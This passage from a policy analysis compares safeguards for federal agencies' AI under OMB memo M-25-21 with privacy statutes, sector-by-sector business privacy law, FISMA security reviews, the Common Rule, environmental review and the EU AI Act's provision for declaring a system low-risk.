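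GAO's finding does not show that DOGE's staff misused data at these agencies. In an earlier audit, GAO found no sign that DOGE's staff had entered the National Labor Relations Board's systems during the months it examined. At the Treasury, where GAO did get enough information, it found that incomplete safeguards had led a DOGE team member to fail to secure information properly. By September 2026, the Treasury bureau involved had carried out none of GAO's six recommendations.

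Veterans Affairs was silent even though it had the fullest answers on AI safeguards in April 2026. A department can do well under a rule the White House asks it to follow and still refuse an outside auditor on a White House priority. If agencies can ignore GAO without consequences, one of the few outside checks on their AI also becomes less reliable.

### What carries over to AI safeguards

The two sets of rules share a basic design, but the legal force behind them is very different.

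| Feature | Privacy rules | M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Two statutes, which only Congress can change | An OMB memorandum, which OMB can replace |
| Starting point for covered systems | An agency may not share a record unless an exception applies | An agency may use a tool unless it is high-impact and lacks the safeguards |
| People covered | The Privacy Act protects citizens and permanent residents | No exclusion for foreigners |
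| Claiming an exception | An agency must publish a new routine use 30 days before relying on it | An agency can downgrade a tool first and publish a summary later |
| Impact assessments | Agencies must publish them if practicable | Agencies need not publish them |
| Failure to comply | No automatic duty to shut a system down | The agency must stop using the tool |

As written, M-25-21 improves on the earlier privacy rules by covering foreign nationals, whom immigration tools mostly affect, and by requiring agencies to stop using high-impact AI that does not meet its requirements. The E-Government Act has no such rule about stopping, which may be one reason so many systems ran for years without an assessment.

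The experience with privacy assessments probably applies best to AI, because officials do nearly the same work in an AI assessment. Agencies with the same instructions will produce assessments of very different quality, and counting the completed ones will not reveal the differences. Homeland Security got its best results when a senior official had privacy as a main duty and could resist pressure to soften the findings. A Chief AI Officer, who must also promote adoption, is less able to resist that pressure. The privacy and civil rights staff on an agency's AI governance board have narrower duties, but they do not control the assessment.

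The OPM ruling applies less well to AI safeguards. A judge can determine whether an agency handed records to people who had no need for them, but "adequate testing" is harder to judge when the agency chooses the method and the passing mark. The workers could also rely on a statute, and M-25-21 is not one. In that respect, the AI safeguards are weaker than even the assessment duty that EPIC struggled to enforce. If Congress did put them in a statute, copying the Privacy Act's damages clause would help few people. Someone wrongly flagged for fraud might, like Cooper, suffer months of worry but no provable financial loss, and would gain more from a court order requiring the agency to test the tool or stop using it.

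## Sector-by-sector privacy law for businesses and its lesson for AI

The Privacy Act began as a 1974 bill by Senator Sam Ervin that would also have covered companies' records and set up a federal privacy board. Congress dropped both ideas and created a study commission, which reported in 1977. The commission advised against a single law for all companies because it did not want one agency to have power over everyone's records, and because it thought banks, insurers and employers used personal information too differently to share one set of rules. Congress has followed that approach ever since, so an American company's privacy duties depend on its industry and the kind of record it holds. This is known as a sectoral regime.

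### How the statutes accumulated

Most of the main privacy statutes followed a particular scandal or a change in an industry. In the late 1960s, congressional hearings revealed that credit bureaus kept secret files on millions of Americans. Some files included neighbors' gossip about a person's drinking or marriage. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 let people see and dispute their files and limited who could buy them.

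In 1974, after press reports that schools kept damaging comments about pupils in files that parents could not read, Senator James Buckley attached the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act to an education bill. The act's main penalty, the loss of federal funding, is so severe that the Education Department went decades without imposing it.

Congress passed the Video Privacy Protection Act of 1988 because a Washington newspaper had obtained a list of the films that Robert Bork, a Supreme Court nominee, and his family had rented. The act stopped rental shops from disclosing such lists, but Congress passed no similar law for bookshops.

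The 1996 health law known as HIPAA was mainly meant to help workers keep their insurance when they changed jobs. It also pushed insurers and doctors toward electronic billing, which made medical records easier to share, so Congress gave itself three years to pass privacy rules. When Congress missed the deadline, HHS wrote the rules instead. Most health care providers and insurers had to comply from April 2003.

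In 1998 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, reported that 89 percent of the children's websites it surveyed collected personal information, but few asked for parents' permission. Congress passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act that year, requiring parental consent for children under 13.

The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 let banks, securities firms and insurers combine, as Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act* explains. A merged company could pool what each part knew about a customer. Earlier that year, Minnesota had sued a bank for selling customers' data to a telemarketer. Congress therefore added privacy and security duties to an otherwise deregulatory bill.

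Sector-by-sector privacy laws leave gaps. Solove and Hartzog (2014), in *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy*, point out that separate laws cover video records and cable records, but none directly protects the data that merchants such as Amazon collect. The two law professors defend much of the American system but still call it a "hodgepodge."

Congress has tried and failed to pass a general privacy law. In 2022 a House committee approved one by 53 votes to 2, but it never reached the House floor. Many Californians in Congress objected that it would override their state's stronger law, while businesses wanted a single national rule. A 2024 bill failed after similar disputes, including one over whether individuals could sue. The existing statutes probably make agreement harder, because regulated industries have already paid to comply with their own rules and states want to keep the laws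 they have passed.

### The same heart rate in three places

Suppose a woman's resting heart rate is 105 beats per minute, which may point to an illness. A hospital, a fitness app and her employer all have the reading.

| Who holds the reading | Main federal law | Who enforces it | What the law mainly requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | HIPAA's privacy rule | HHS | Written permission for most uses beyond treatment, payment and running the hospital |
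| Fitness app | The FTC Act and the FTC's rule on health data breaches | FTC | No deceptive or unfair practices, and notice if the app discloses health data without permission |
| Employer | The Americans with Disabilities Act | Equal Employment Opportunity Commission | Confidential, separate files for results from medical checks, if the employer has at least 15 workers |

The reading is equally revealing in all three places. The hospital usually needs her written permission to give it to an advertiser. The app's company must not deceive her, but a long privacy policy may be enough to meet that requirement. The employer's duties depend partly on how it got the reading, because the disability law mainly protects what employers learn from medical questions and examinations.

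A company can influence which law applies by changing its business arrangements. If an app handles patients' health readings on a hospital's behalf, HIPAA applies to the app company as the hospital's contractor. If the company instead sells the app directly to patients, and a patient asks the hospital to send it her records, HIPAA doesn't protect the app's copy. Similarly, HIPAA covers data from an employer's wellness program if the employer offers it through its group health plan, but not if the employer runs it separately.

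Companies sometimes make these choices for reasons other than avoiding regulation. A small company, for example, may sell to consumers because hospitals take years to sign contracts. But a company can also reduce its legal duties this way without changing its software or the personal information it holds, much as a federal agency can avoid the minimum practices by reclassifying a tool.

The FTC can still act after the fact. In 2023 it fined GoodRx, a drug discount service, $1.5 million for sharing users' health information with companies such as Facebook and Google without telling the users. GoodRx had promised not to do this, which made the case easier.

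### One law, several regulators

The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act comes close to an experiment in letting agencies write their own safeguards. Congress gave every financial firm the same three aims: keep customers' records secure and confidential, guard against foreseeable threats to them, and prevent unauthorized access that could seriously harm or inconvenience a customer. Each regulator then wrote the standards for its own firms. A thief can do as much damage with a Social Security number stolen from a broker as with one stolen from a bank, so large differences between the standards need an explanation other than the harm a theft can cause.

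Congress told the agencies to make their rules on privacy notices consistent and comparable, though not necessarily identical, and left them more freedom on security. Most could issue security guidelines, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the FTC had to write formal rules, as the FTC's *Consumer information; safeguard standards* noted in proposing the agency's rule.

#### Who moved first

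The SEC, which regulates brokers, investment funds and investment advisers, adopted its rule on June 22, 2000, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2000). The rule did little more than repeat the three aims and require firms to adopt policies to meet them.

In early 2001, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the regulator for savings banks issued nearly identical guidelines, which called for each bank to have a written security program suited to its size and activities. In 2005 they added instructions for breaches, under which a bank should tell customers as soon as possible if it finds that their sensitive information has been misused or that misuse is reasonably possible.

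The FTC covers financial businesses that no other regulator supervises for this purpose, including mortgage lenders, payday lenders, tax preparers and debt collectors. Its 2002 rule, which took effect in May 2003, required a written program, an employee to coordinate it, a risk assessment, regular testing and contracts that bind outside suppliers to protect the data. The rule's text was much more specific than the SEC's.

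The SEC fell further behind. In its *Regulation S-P* (2008) proposal, it called for more specific safeguards and procedures for handling breaches, and expressed concern that some firms were not updating their defenses. The law firm Goodwin reported in *SEC Proposes Expansion of Privacy Regulation* (2008) that the SEC's security requirements had not kept pace with those of the bank regulators and others. The proposal never became a rule, possibly because of the financial crisis that autumn. The SEC did not complete the update until 2024, when it adopted the first major changes to its rule since 2000, according to the National Law Review's *SEC Finalizes Amendments to Regulation S-P*.

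Alabama did not pass a breach notification law until 2018. In 2010, if hackers stole an Alabama resident's details from her bank, bank regulators expected the bank to warn her when misuse was likely, but no federal or state rule required a warning if they stole the same details from her broker or mortgage lender.

#### How the standards compare now

| | Bank regulators | FTC | SEC |
|---|---|---|---|
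| First standard | Guidelines, 2001 | Rule, 2002 | Rule, 2000 |
| Main changes | 2005, 2021 | 2021, 2023 | 2024 |
| Telling customers about a breach | As soon as possible if misuse has occurred or is reasonably possible | Not required by the FTC's rule | Within 30 days, unless the firm finds that substantial harm is unlikely |
| Telling the regulator | Within 36 hours for serious disruptions | Within 30 days if the breach affects at least 500 consumers | Not part of this rule |
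| Small firms | Program scaled to size | Some exemptions below 5,000 consumers | No exemption, but more time to comply |

A comparison by CSBS (2024), the association of state bank supervisors, lists a 36-hour reporting deadline for banks and a 30-day deadline under the FTC's rule. The 36-hour rule covers incidents that disrupt a bank's operations or threaten the financial system, while the FTC's rule covers the theft of unencrypted customer information. Banks have to report quickly because regulators may need to stop a failure from spreading. That is a good reason for the shorter deadline, but it does not explain why a bank's customer gets a warning that a payday lender's customer may not.

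The FTC rewrote its Safeguards Rule in 2021, after a review that began in 2016. Industry groups mostly opposed the changes, while consumer advocates and security experts mostly supported them, according to the FTC's *Standards for Safeguarding Customer Information* (2021). Firms now have to put one qualified person in charge of security and report to their boards. Hunton's *FTC Announces Significant Updates to GLB Safeguards Rule* lists some of the technical requirements, such as encrypting customer data and using more than one method to check a user's identity.

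The FTC revised its definition of encryption to keep firms from gaming it. Under the draft, a firm could have scrambled or redacted data in a way that common software could reverse and still claimed to encrypt it. The final rule ties encryption to accepted cryptographic standards but doesn't name a product or method. This is close to what the content test for a floor requires, since firms can choose how to comply and an outsider can check whether they did.

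The FTC's two Republican commissioners dissented because of the burden on smaller firms, JD Supra reported. The FTC had partly addressed this concern by exempting firms with data on fewer than 5,000 consumers from the written risk assessment, the breach response plan and the yearly report to the board. In 2024 the SEC instead applied its requirements to firms of every size, because small firms are vulnerable to breaches too. The agencies reached different judgments from similar evidence, and both judgments may be reasonable. But a small firm's customers get different protection depending on which agency regulates the firm.

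Coverage also varied by agency. Until 2021, the FTC's rule left out companies that bring buyers and sellers together, although the other agencies already covered similar activities. The SEC's rule until 2024 left out transfer agents, which keep records of who owns a company's shares. Some private investment funds still fall outside the SEC's rule, though the FTC's may cover them.

#### Whether the differences follow the risk

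In *Regulation S-P* (2024), the SEC acknowledges "some areas of divergence" from other regulators' standards. Its reasons for particular differences are often sensible. For example, it let firms design their own procedures for responding to breaches because firms vary in size and complexity. But its delay in updating the rule is harder to defend. Brokers reported more than 233 million customer accounts in 2023, and the SEC already believed by 2008 that the danger was growing. When the SEC (2024) adopted the changes, its chair, Gary Gensler, said that the nature, scale and impact of data breaches had changed substantially in 24 years.

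Firms under a weak rule did not always have weak security. When SEC staff examined a sample of firms in the mid-2010s, 82 percent of brokers but only 51 percent of investment advisers had written policies for limiting the damage from a cyberattack or recovering from one. Brokers also had to follow rules on identity theft and system failures. Breach notification laws in customers' own states helped as well. California's took effect in 2003, and every state had one by 2018.

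But state laws recreated the problem in a different form. The SEC found that half of the states specified what a breach notice must contain. Some firms sent different letters about the same breach depending on where customers lived, and residents of one state could get a warning while residents of another got none.

The comparison covers rules rather than thefts, so it cannot show that brokers' customers lost more than banks' customers. It also favors agency choice in some ways. The regulators did learn from one another, and their standards have become more similar. Formal rules also did not prove stronger than guidelines. The bank regulators were required to issue only guidelines but acted sooner on breaches, and banks take guidelines seriously because examiners visit them regularly. Still, the SEC took 19 years to require what the bank regulators had asked for in 2005. Large brokers then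 had 18 months to comply and small ones 24, according to Wilson Sonsini's *SEC Expands Security and Breach Notification Requirements for Investment Firms* (2024).

Delay is a greater concern under M-25-21 than it was at the SEC, because the SEC was writing rules for outside companies, while an agency under M-25-21 decides what counts as adequate testing for its own software.

### What defenders of the sectoral regime can claim

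#### Settlements as a kind of case law

The best argument for the American system is that the FTC serves as a general backstop. Most large companies publish privacy policies, and the FTC can act against a company that breaks its promises or treats consumers unfairly, whatever it sells. Solove and Hartzog argue that this makes the FTC the broadest and most influential privacy regulator in the country.

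Nearly all of the FTC's privacy cases have ended in settlements, so there are few court decisions to study. Company lawyers instead read the settlements closely to work out what the FTC will accept next. Solove and Hartzog argue that the settlements have come to work like the common law, the body of rules that judges build up case by case. Early cases mostly punished broken promises. Later ones targeted practices that were unfair even without a promise, such as changing a privacy policy for data already collected, setting harmful defaults or neglecting security. Settlements often require a company to set up a full privacy program and have outside professionals assess it. Vague standards have gradually become specific enough to resemble rules.

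FTC enforcement would answer part of the complaint about gaps in sector-by-sector law, because a company that HIPAA doesn't cover still has to deal with the FTC. But a settlement binds only the company that signs it, and a company may sign to avoid a costly trial even if it thinks the FTC is wrong. Rybnicek and Wright (2014), in *Defining Section 5 of the FTC Act*, argued for formal guidelines instead of this case-by-case method. Wright was an FTC commissioner at the time, though the article mainly concerned the FTC's competition powers.

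Two companies did fight the FTC over data security. The hotel group Wyndham argued that the FTC had no power to regulate it and lost in a federal appeals court in 2015. In 2018 another appeals court threw out the FTC's order against LabMD, a medical testing laboratory, because the order demanded reasonable security without saying what LabMD had to do. Hartzog and Solove defended the FTC's broad powers while both disputes were under way. The LabMD decision does not disprove their view, but it means a standard vague enough to cover every company may be too vague to enforce against one that refuses to settle.

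Congress also limited the FTC's authority, which generally doesn't cover banks or nonprofits, including many hospitals. After Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019, *The FTC Can Rise to the Privacy Challenge* (Hoofnagle, Hartzog and Solove, 2019) argued that the agency could protect privacy but needed help from Congress. In 2021, the Supreme Court took away one of the FTC's main ways of recovering money for consumers.

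#### Vague rules and strong privacy offices

Bamberger and Mulligan, who had earlier compared the passport and border chips, published interviews in 2011 with nine corporate privacy chiefs whom their peers regarded as leaders in the field. The privacy chiefs said that detailed statutes mattered less to them than the FTC's vague and shifting idea of unfairness and the bad publicity from breach notices. A company can satisfy a precise rule by assigning someone to complete a checklist, but to satisfy a vague one it needs a senior person who can guess what the regulator and the public will object to next and who has enough authority to change a product.

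This complicates the view that floors should be as specific as possible. But the interviews covered the best companies in the field, so they show how vague rules can affect well-run companies, not ordinary ones. The pattern also depended on an outside regulator that could embarrass or punish a company for misreading the rules. M-25-21 is vague too, but the people who interpret it rarely face such a regulator. When Bamberger and Mulligan extended their research to Europe, they found the strongest corporate privacy offices in the United States and Germany. Germany has a general privacy law, so strong privacy offices do not depend on dividing the law by sector.

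#### States above the federal minimum

Several federal privacy statutes let states set stricter rules. HIPAA is a floor because a state can protect medical records more strictly but not less. In 2023, Washington State went well beyond HIPAA with a law that covers health data outside hospitals and lets consumers sue. A fitness app with users in Washington may find it easier to apply those rules everywhere than to separate its users by state.

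States can therefore make up for a weak national minimum, but only where legislators choose to, and the Alabama example shows how long that can take. Moving to a state with better protection is rarely practical, because someone's employer, school and doctor may all be in one state. States generally cannot regulate how federal agencies use AI, so they cannot make up for an agency's weak standards in the same way.

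### Two tests with private AI

In *No new acronyms required*, Clearwater, a privacy lawyer, applies the case for sectoral law to AI. He argues that existing privacy, civil rights, consumer and cybersecurity laws cover AI, because a discriminatory hiring decision is illegal whether or not software made it. He places the main responsibility on the company that uses a model, since risks become concrete in the context of use. This makes sense if someone already regulates that context.

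*Designing Agencies* (Gersen, 2011) gives a way to check whether any agency has authority over a subject. Congress can give authority to one agency or to several, and it can cover the whole subject or only part of it. If two agencies can act on the same matter, their jurisdictions overlap. If neither can, Gersen calls the gap underlap, which scholars have studied much less than overlap.

A second agency does not always catch what the first one misses. Gersen describes a model by the political scientist Michael Ting in which overlap helps when agencies want something different from Congress. When their aims are close to those of Congress, each agency may do less and rely on the other.

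Underlap can also come from agencies that decline to use their powers. Agencies do not always want more territory, despite some theories to the contrary. The Environmental Protection Agency once insisted that it had no authority over greenhouse gases, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) said the same about tobacco for many years. An agency may prefer to avoid a controversial subject, and since *Loper Bright*, extending an old statute to cover a new product has become riskier in court.

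#### A bank's credit model

Suppose a bank uses a statistical model to decide who gets a loan. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 bans discrimination and requires the bank to tell rejected applicants why. The Fair Credit Reporting Act covers the data from credit bureaus. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the Justice Department and the bank's own regulator can each enforce at least part of these laws, so their authority overlaps. The 1974 Act applies to the lending decision, so the bank cannot avoid it by buying a different kind of model. But enforcement can weaken at all of these agencies at once. The discrimination a model is most likely to produce is unequal effects without a discriminatory motive, and in April 2025 President Trump told agencies to stop prioritizing cases about policies that have such effects.

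Bank regulators have loosened their supervision of models themselves. Their 2011 guidance on model risk, meaning the risk of losses or bad decisions from a wrong or misused model, called for testing by people who had not built the model, among other things. On April 17, 2026, the agencies replaced it. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the change as a way to fit each bank's practices to its own risks. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) adds that banks will face no supervisory criticism for not following the new guidance, which the OCC expects to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit scoring models.

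The new guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. The agencies excluded both because they consider them new and quickly changing. Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* points out that the guidance still covers other AI models.

The same bank could therefore assess the applicant with either a system that calculates a score from thousands of past loans or an AI agent that reads the applicant's bank statements and recommends a decision. A wrong refusal does the same harm in both cases, but the guidance on testing covers only the scoring system, even though the agent is newer and the bank probably understands it less well. The regulators have authority over both systems but have chosen not to extend the guidance to agents. They may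 have good reason, since detailed guidance on agents could be out of date within a year. In April the agencies said they would soon ask the public for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

Banks still have a general duty to operate safely, and the discrimination law applies to both systems. In Clearwater's terms, existing law covers this use of AI. But it works like a floor only for discrimination and the duty to explain a refusal. The quality of testing depends on the bank's size, the type of model and the bank's own judgment.

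#### A general chatbot giving health advice

Suppose someone with chest pain asks a general-purpose chatbot whether it is safe to wait until morning. A doctor who answered badly could lose their license, and a hospital that leaked the conversation could face enforcement by HHS. The chatbot's maker is neither a doctor nor a hospital, and HIPAA does not apply to what people type into a consumer product.

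The FDA regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease. The 2016 exclusion for software that advises health professionals does not cover chatbots for consumers. But a company can describe its chatbot as a source of general information and tell users not to rely on it for diagnosis, which makes it harder to show that the company intends a medical use. In January 2026 the FDA updated its policy on low-risk wellness products, which it generally leaves alone if they are sold without claims about disease.

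That month OpenAI introduced a health section in ChatGPT that lets users link their medical records and fitness app data. The company said the service was not for diagnosis or treatment. Patients can now move a heart rate reading that HIPAA protects at the hospital into a chatbot conversation, where it can lose that protection.

The FTC could act if the company exaggerated the chatbot's accuracy or broke its privacy promises. It could also treat a dangerous product as unfair, but would have to prove that the product caused, or was likely to cause, substantial harm that users could not reasonably avoid. A company that clearly warns users that its chatbot makes mistakes has a better defense, even if many of them ignore the warning. The injured user could sue, but only after the heart attack had happened.

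This is close to underlap. Several agencies can reach part of the problem, but none is clearly responsible for checking, before millions of people use the chatbot, how often it tells someone having a heart attack to wait. Clearwater's advice to focus on the company that uses the model does not help much either, because the user of a general chatbot chooses the context, and the company can say it never offered a medical service.

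Gersen suggests that unclear boundaries can encourage agencies to build expertise and compete for a new subject. There are some signs of this. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots, particularly for children. Two months later the FDA asked its outside advisers about mental health devices that use generative AI. Neither step set a standard for the accuracy of medical answers.

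In August 2025 Illinois banned companies from offering therapy through AI without a licensed professional, and since January 2026 California has banned AI products from implying that their advice comes from a licensed professional. Both laws target services that resemble a regulated profession, so they would have little effect on a chatbot that calls itself an assistant and gives a wrong answer about chest pain.

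The federal government's rules for its own AI are broader. M-25-21 does not exclude generative AI, and its coverage does not depend on how a vendor advertises a product. If Veterans Affairs offered the same chatbot to its patients for advice on symptoms, the tool would probably fall into OMB's medical category, and the department would have to test it before launch or explain in writing why the category did not apply. If a veteran used the chatbot on their own, not through the department, no federal rule would require such a test unless the FDA treated the chatbot as a medical device.

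## Ways to combine a common minimum with agency choice

Federal agencies already work under common minimums in computer security, research on people and environmental review, and each leaves them some choice. The European Union's AI Act, which covers companies as well as governments, has a provision much like a downgrade. The four tests of a floor (coverage, content, exit and enforcement) apply to all these arrangements.

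### Information security

The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA), which updated a 2002 law, makes each agency responsible for securing its own computer systems. The Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes the standards. An official first rates the harm that would follow if someone stole a system's information, altered it or made it unavailable. Each rating is low, moderate or high, and the system's overall rating is the highest of the three. A benefits database might rate moderate for theft, low for unavailability and high for alteration, because a false entry could stop someone's payments. Its overall rating would then be high.

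NIST sets a list of controls for each level, such as limits on who can log in and a tested plan for recovering data. The current lists have 149 controls for low systems, 287 for moderate and 370 for high. Agencies can adjust a list to suit a system if they document why, and a senior official must accept the remaining risk before the system goes live.

Agencies rate their own systems and can rate them too low, but even the lowest rating requires 149 controls. Under M-25-21, downgrading a tool removes all seven minimum practices. A graded scale gives agencies less to gain from deliberately underrating a system and reduces the harm when they do. It would also make Friedler's broader test for AI more practical, because a tool that plays a small part in a decision could get a short list of safeguards.

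FISMA also requires an agency's inspector general or an independent auditor to evaluate the agency's security program every year. Evaluators use a common set of questions, the *FY 2025 IG FISMA Reporting Metrics* (2025), from OMB and the council of federal inspectors general (CIGIE). They rate the program on a five-level scale, from improvised to fully optimized, and it normally has to reach Level 4 to count as effective.

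GAO found that 18 of 23 large civilian agencies had ineffective FISMA programs in 2021 and 15 did in 2022, according to FEDweek's *GAO Calls FISMA Implementation ‘Mostly Ineffective’*. By then agencies had been working under the law for twenty years. Agencies and inspectors general told GAO that some of the questions were not useful. ExecutiveGov reports that GAO wanted OMB to take more account of risk, staffing and agency size.

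Small agencies can pass, however. The Farm Credit Administration Office of Inspector General (2025) rated its agency's program effective, although the agency, a regulator of farm lenders, has only a few hundred employees. The latest security reviews of three larger agencies are worth comparing with their AI records.

| Agency | Security review for fiscal 2025 | AI safeguards in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
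| Environmental Protection Agency | Level 4 overall, and on 19 of 25 questions | Requirements incomplete for its one deployed high-impact tool in April |
| Veterans Affairs | Continuing deficiencies, though the department disputes the findings | All fields filled in for its 90 deployed high-impact tools |
| Small Business Administration | Below the baseline in nine of ten areas | No process for identifying high-impact uses |

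The ratings come from the EPA Office of Inspector General (2026), MeriTalk's *Audit Faults VA FISMA Compliance but Agency Disagrees* and FedScoop. Veterans Affairs looks best on the measure it reported itself but bad on the one auditors checked. It may be better at AI safeguards than at security, but no outsider has examined those 90 tools as closely as auditors examine its networks each year.

Audits do not make an agency act. In November 2014, the inspector general of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) reported that 11 of the agency's systems lacked valid security authorizations and suggested shutting such systems down. OPM kept them running. The next month, hackers who had already copied millions of background investigation files took the personnel records of 4.2 million people. Shutting systems down might not have stopped them, but OPM's managers could reject the advice without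 anyone's approval.

Since 2014 the Department of Homeland Security has been able to issue binding security orders to civilian agencies, including in emergencies. In December 2020, after hackers tampered with network software made by SolarWinds, the department's cybersecurity agency ordered them to disconnect the affected products immediately. OMB could order an agency to stop using an AI tool, but no office has the specific job of finding dangerous AI tools and issuing such orders.

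### Research on people

The rules for research on human subjects follow a different model, in which many agencies adopt the same text. In 1972, the press revealed that government doctors in Tuskegee, Alabama, had for decades left Black men with syphilis untreated to study the disease. Congress and the health department responded with rules on consent and independent review, but other agencies' rules varied. In 1991, fifteen departments and agencies each issued the same policy, the Common Rule, as their own regulation.

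Under *Accardi*, courts require agencies to follow their own rules. If each agency adopted the AI safeguards as a regulation, it could no longer object in court that the rules were only OMB's.

The Common Rule's reviewers are also more independent than M-25-21's. A review board of at least five members must approve a study before it starts. The board must include someone who is not a scientist and someone with no other connection to the institution, and members with a conflict of interest cannot take part in the decision. M-25-21 requires one reviewer, who can work in the office that wants the tool.

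Coverage is weaker because the rule exempts several kinds of low-risk research, such as many surveys, and does not specify who decides whether a study qualifies. The HHS office that oversees the rule advises institutions not to leave the decision to the researcher. In 2015 the agencies proposed an online questionnaire that researchers could use to exempt their own studies, but they left it out of the final 2017 revision.

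One Common Rule exemption benefits the agencies themselves. In 1976, a federal judge in Georgia ruled that a Medicaid experiment with copayments needed a review board's approval. The health department exempted such projects in 1983, and the Common Rule kept the exemption for studies of public benefit programs. It now expressly includes projects under the law that Medicare uses to test new ways of paying for care, so patients in those projects get less protection under the Common Rule than volunteers in many university psychology experiments. One such project, WISeR, tests AI and other technology in deciding whether to approve certain treatments in advance. Langevin worries that it could delay or deny necessary care.

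An agency must publish a project on a public list before it can use this exemption. If an agency head wants to waive part of the rule for some other study, the agency must notify the HHS office in advance and publish its justification. Under M-25-21, by contrast, an agency can tell OMB about a waiver up to 30 days after granting it.

The Common Rule's uniformity has drawbacks. The agencies began revising the 1991 text in 2011 and did not require general compliance with the new version until 2019. The Justice Department did not join the 2017 revision, so two versions were in use, and the Food and Drug Administration has always had its own rules. By contrast, OMB replaced M-24-10 in about two months. Such speed helps agencies get rid of bad rules, but it also makes good rules easier to lose.

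HHS can shut down research at an institution that breaks the rule. In July 2001, after a healthy volunteer died in an asthma study at Johns Hopkins University, it stopped most of the university's federally funded research on people for several days. But GAO reported in 2023 that the HHS office that enforces the rule made only three or four routine inspections a year, while about 2,300 review boards were operating in the United States. Institutions mostly police themselves and face a small risk of a very large penalty.

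### Environmental review

A single statute established the environmental reviews that Biber studied, and central regulations followed. In 1977, President Carter ordered the Council on Environmental Quality to write rules that would bind every agency. The 1978 regulations defined the statute's main terms and gave the public at least 45 days to comment on a draft study. Agencies could write their own lists of routine actions that needed no study, known as categorical exclusions, but had to consult the council and publish the proposed lists for comment before adopting them.

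A federal appeals court panel stated in November 2024 that the council never had the power to issue binding rules. On January 20, 2025, President Trump revoked Carter's order and told the council to propose withdrawing these regulations. The withdrawal took effect on April 11, and the council made it final in January 2026.

Agencies began publishing replacements at the end of June 2025, and these differ in legal form as well as detail. The Agriculture Department merged the regulations of seven of its agencies into one, and the Defense Department replaced the military services' separate rules with a single set of procedures. Both changes made rules more uniform within the department. But the Interior and Energy departments moved most of their requirements out of regulations and into guidance, which they can change without asking for comments. Interior's new handbook generally lets officials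 decide whether to publish a draft study.

The National Environmental Policy Act still sets a minimum for all agencies. In 2023 Congress added page limits and deadlines of one year for shorter environmental studies and two years for full ones. The Council on Environmental Quality also gave agencies a template, which keeps their procedures fairly similar. However, Congress also made it easier for agencies to borrow each other's categorical exclusions, which exempt certain types of action from these studies. An agency can now adopt another's exclusion after consulting that agency and notifying the public, so a loose exemption can spread.

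People can still sue, but in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court told judges to defer substantially to agencies' choices about what a study covers and in how much detail. *Loper Bright* does not prevent this deference, because these choices are judgments about facts and scope rather than the meaning of the law.

It is too early to know whether the studies have become worse. Defenders of the change can point out that the old system was slow, since the council calculated that full studies finished between 2010 and 2018 had taken four and a half years on average. The legal lesson for AI does not depend on whether the regulations were good. They had survived seven presidents before a new one removed them by revoking an executive order, and M-25-21 is even easier to remove.

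### Declaring a system low-risk in Europe

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lists high-risk uses of AI, including many in hiring, credit, public benefits and policing. Under Article 6(3), a provider, meaning whoever develops a system or has it developed and supplies it under their own name, can declare that a listed system is not high-risk. The system must pose no significant risk of harm, and it must perform a narrow procedural task, improve work that a person has already finished, spot departures from earlier patterns of decisions without replacing human judgment, or only prepare for an assessment.

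These conditions are about as open to argument as "principal basis." HHS could plausibly call its software for reports on separated families a narrow procedural tool. But the Act, unlike M-25-21, always treats a listed system as high-risk if it profiles people. Profiling means using personal data automatically to evaluate someone, for example by predicting their performance at work.

A company selling software that scores job applicants in Europe will find it hard to avoid the high-risk rules, however carefully recruiters review the scores. OPM's advice lets an American agency treat the same software as not high-impact if officials can trace each score and reach their own conclusions. An outsider can check whether software scores people much more easily than whether officials read the applications. The European test will sometimes cover a harmless tool, but a provider cannot avoid it by describing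 favorably how an office uses the software.

The provider must write down its assessment before selling the system or putting it into use, give the assessment to national authorities if they ask, and register the system in an EU database. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed dropping the registration duty. Lawmakers kept it, and the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, calls registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability."

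However, they shortened the entry, which will no longer include a summary of why the provider considers the system not high-risk or a list of the countries where it is available. The provider still has to name the condition it relies on. A reader might learn that a company considers its product a narrow procedural tool, but would need a regulator's help to see why. On paper M-25-21 is stricter here, because agencies must publish a justification when they downgrade a use presumed to be high-impact. Systems for policing, migration and border control go in a part of the database that the public cannot see.

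The amendments took effect on July 27, 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. They also postponed the rules for listed systems, including Article 6(3), from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. Once the rules apply, national authorities can reclassify a system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid them. The Commission has so far issued only draft guidelines on classification, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*. Nobody can yet tell how often companies will claim the Article 6(3) exemption or how often regulators will object.

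| Arrangement | Coverage | Content | Exit | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information security | Agency rates its systems, but all get some controls | Detailed and easy to audit | An official can accept the risk | Yearly outside reviews, emergency orders |
| Common Rule | Exemptions, some very broad | Review board with an outside member | Advance notice and published reasons | Suspension of research, few inspections |
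| Environmental review since 2025 | Statute, minus each agency's exclusions | Statute plus agency procedures | Agencies can borrow exclusions | Lawsuits, with deference to agencies |
| Article 6(3) | Provider decides, but profiling always counts | Same requirements for all high-risk systems | Registration, with reasons kept on file | Reclassification and fines, starting in late 2027 |
| M-25-21 | Agency decides | Seven practices, with the agency setting the depth | Downgrade, waiver or pilot | OMB, if it chooses |

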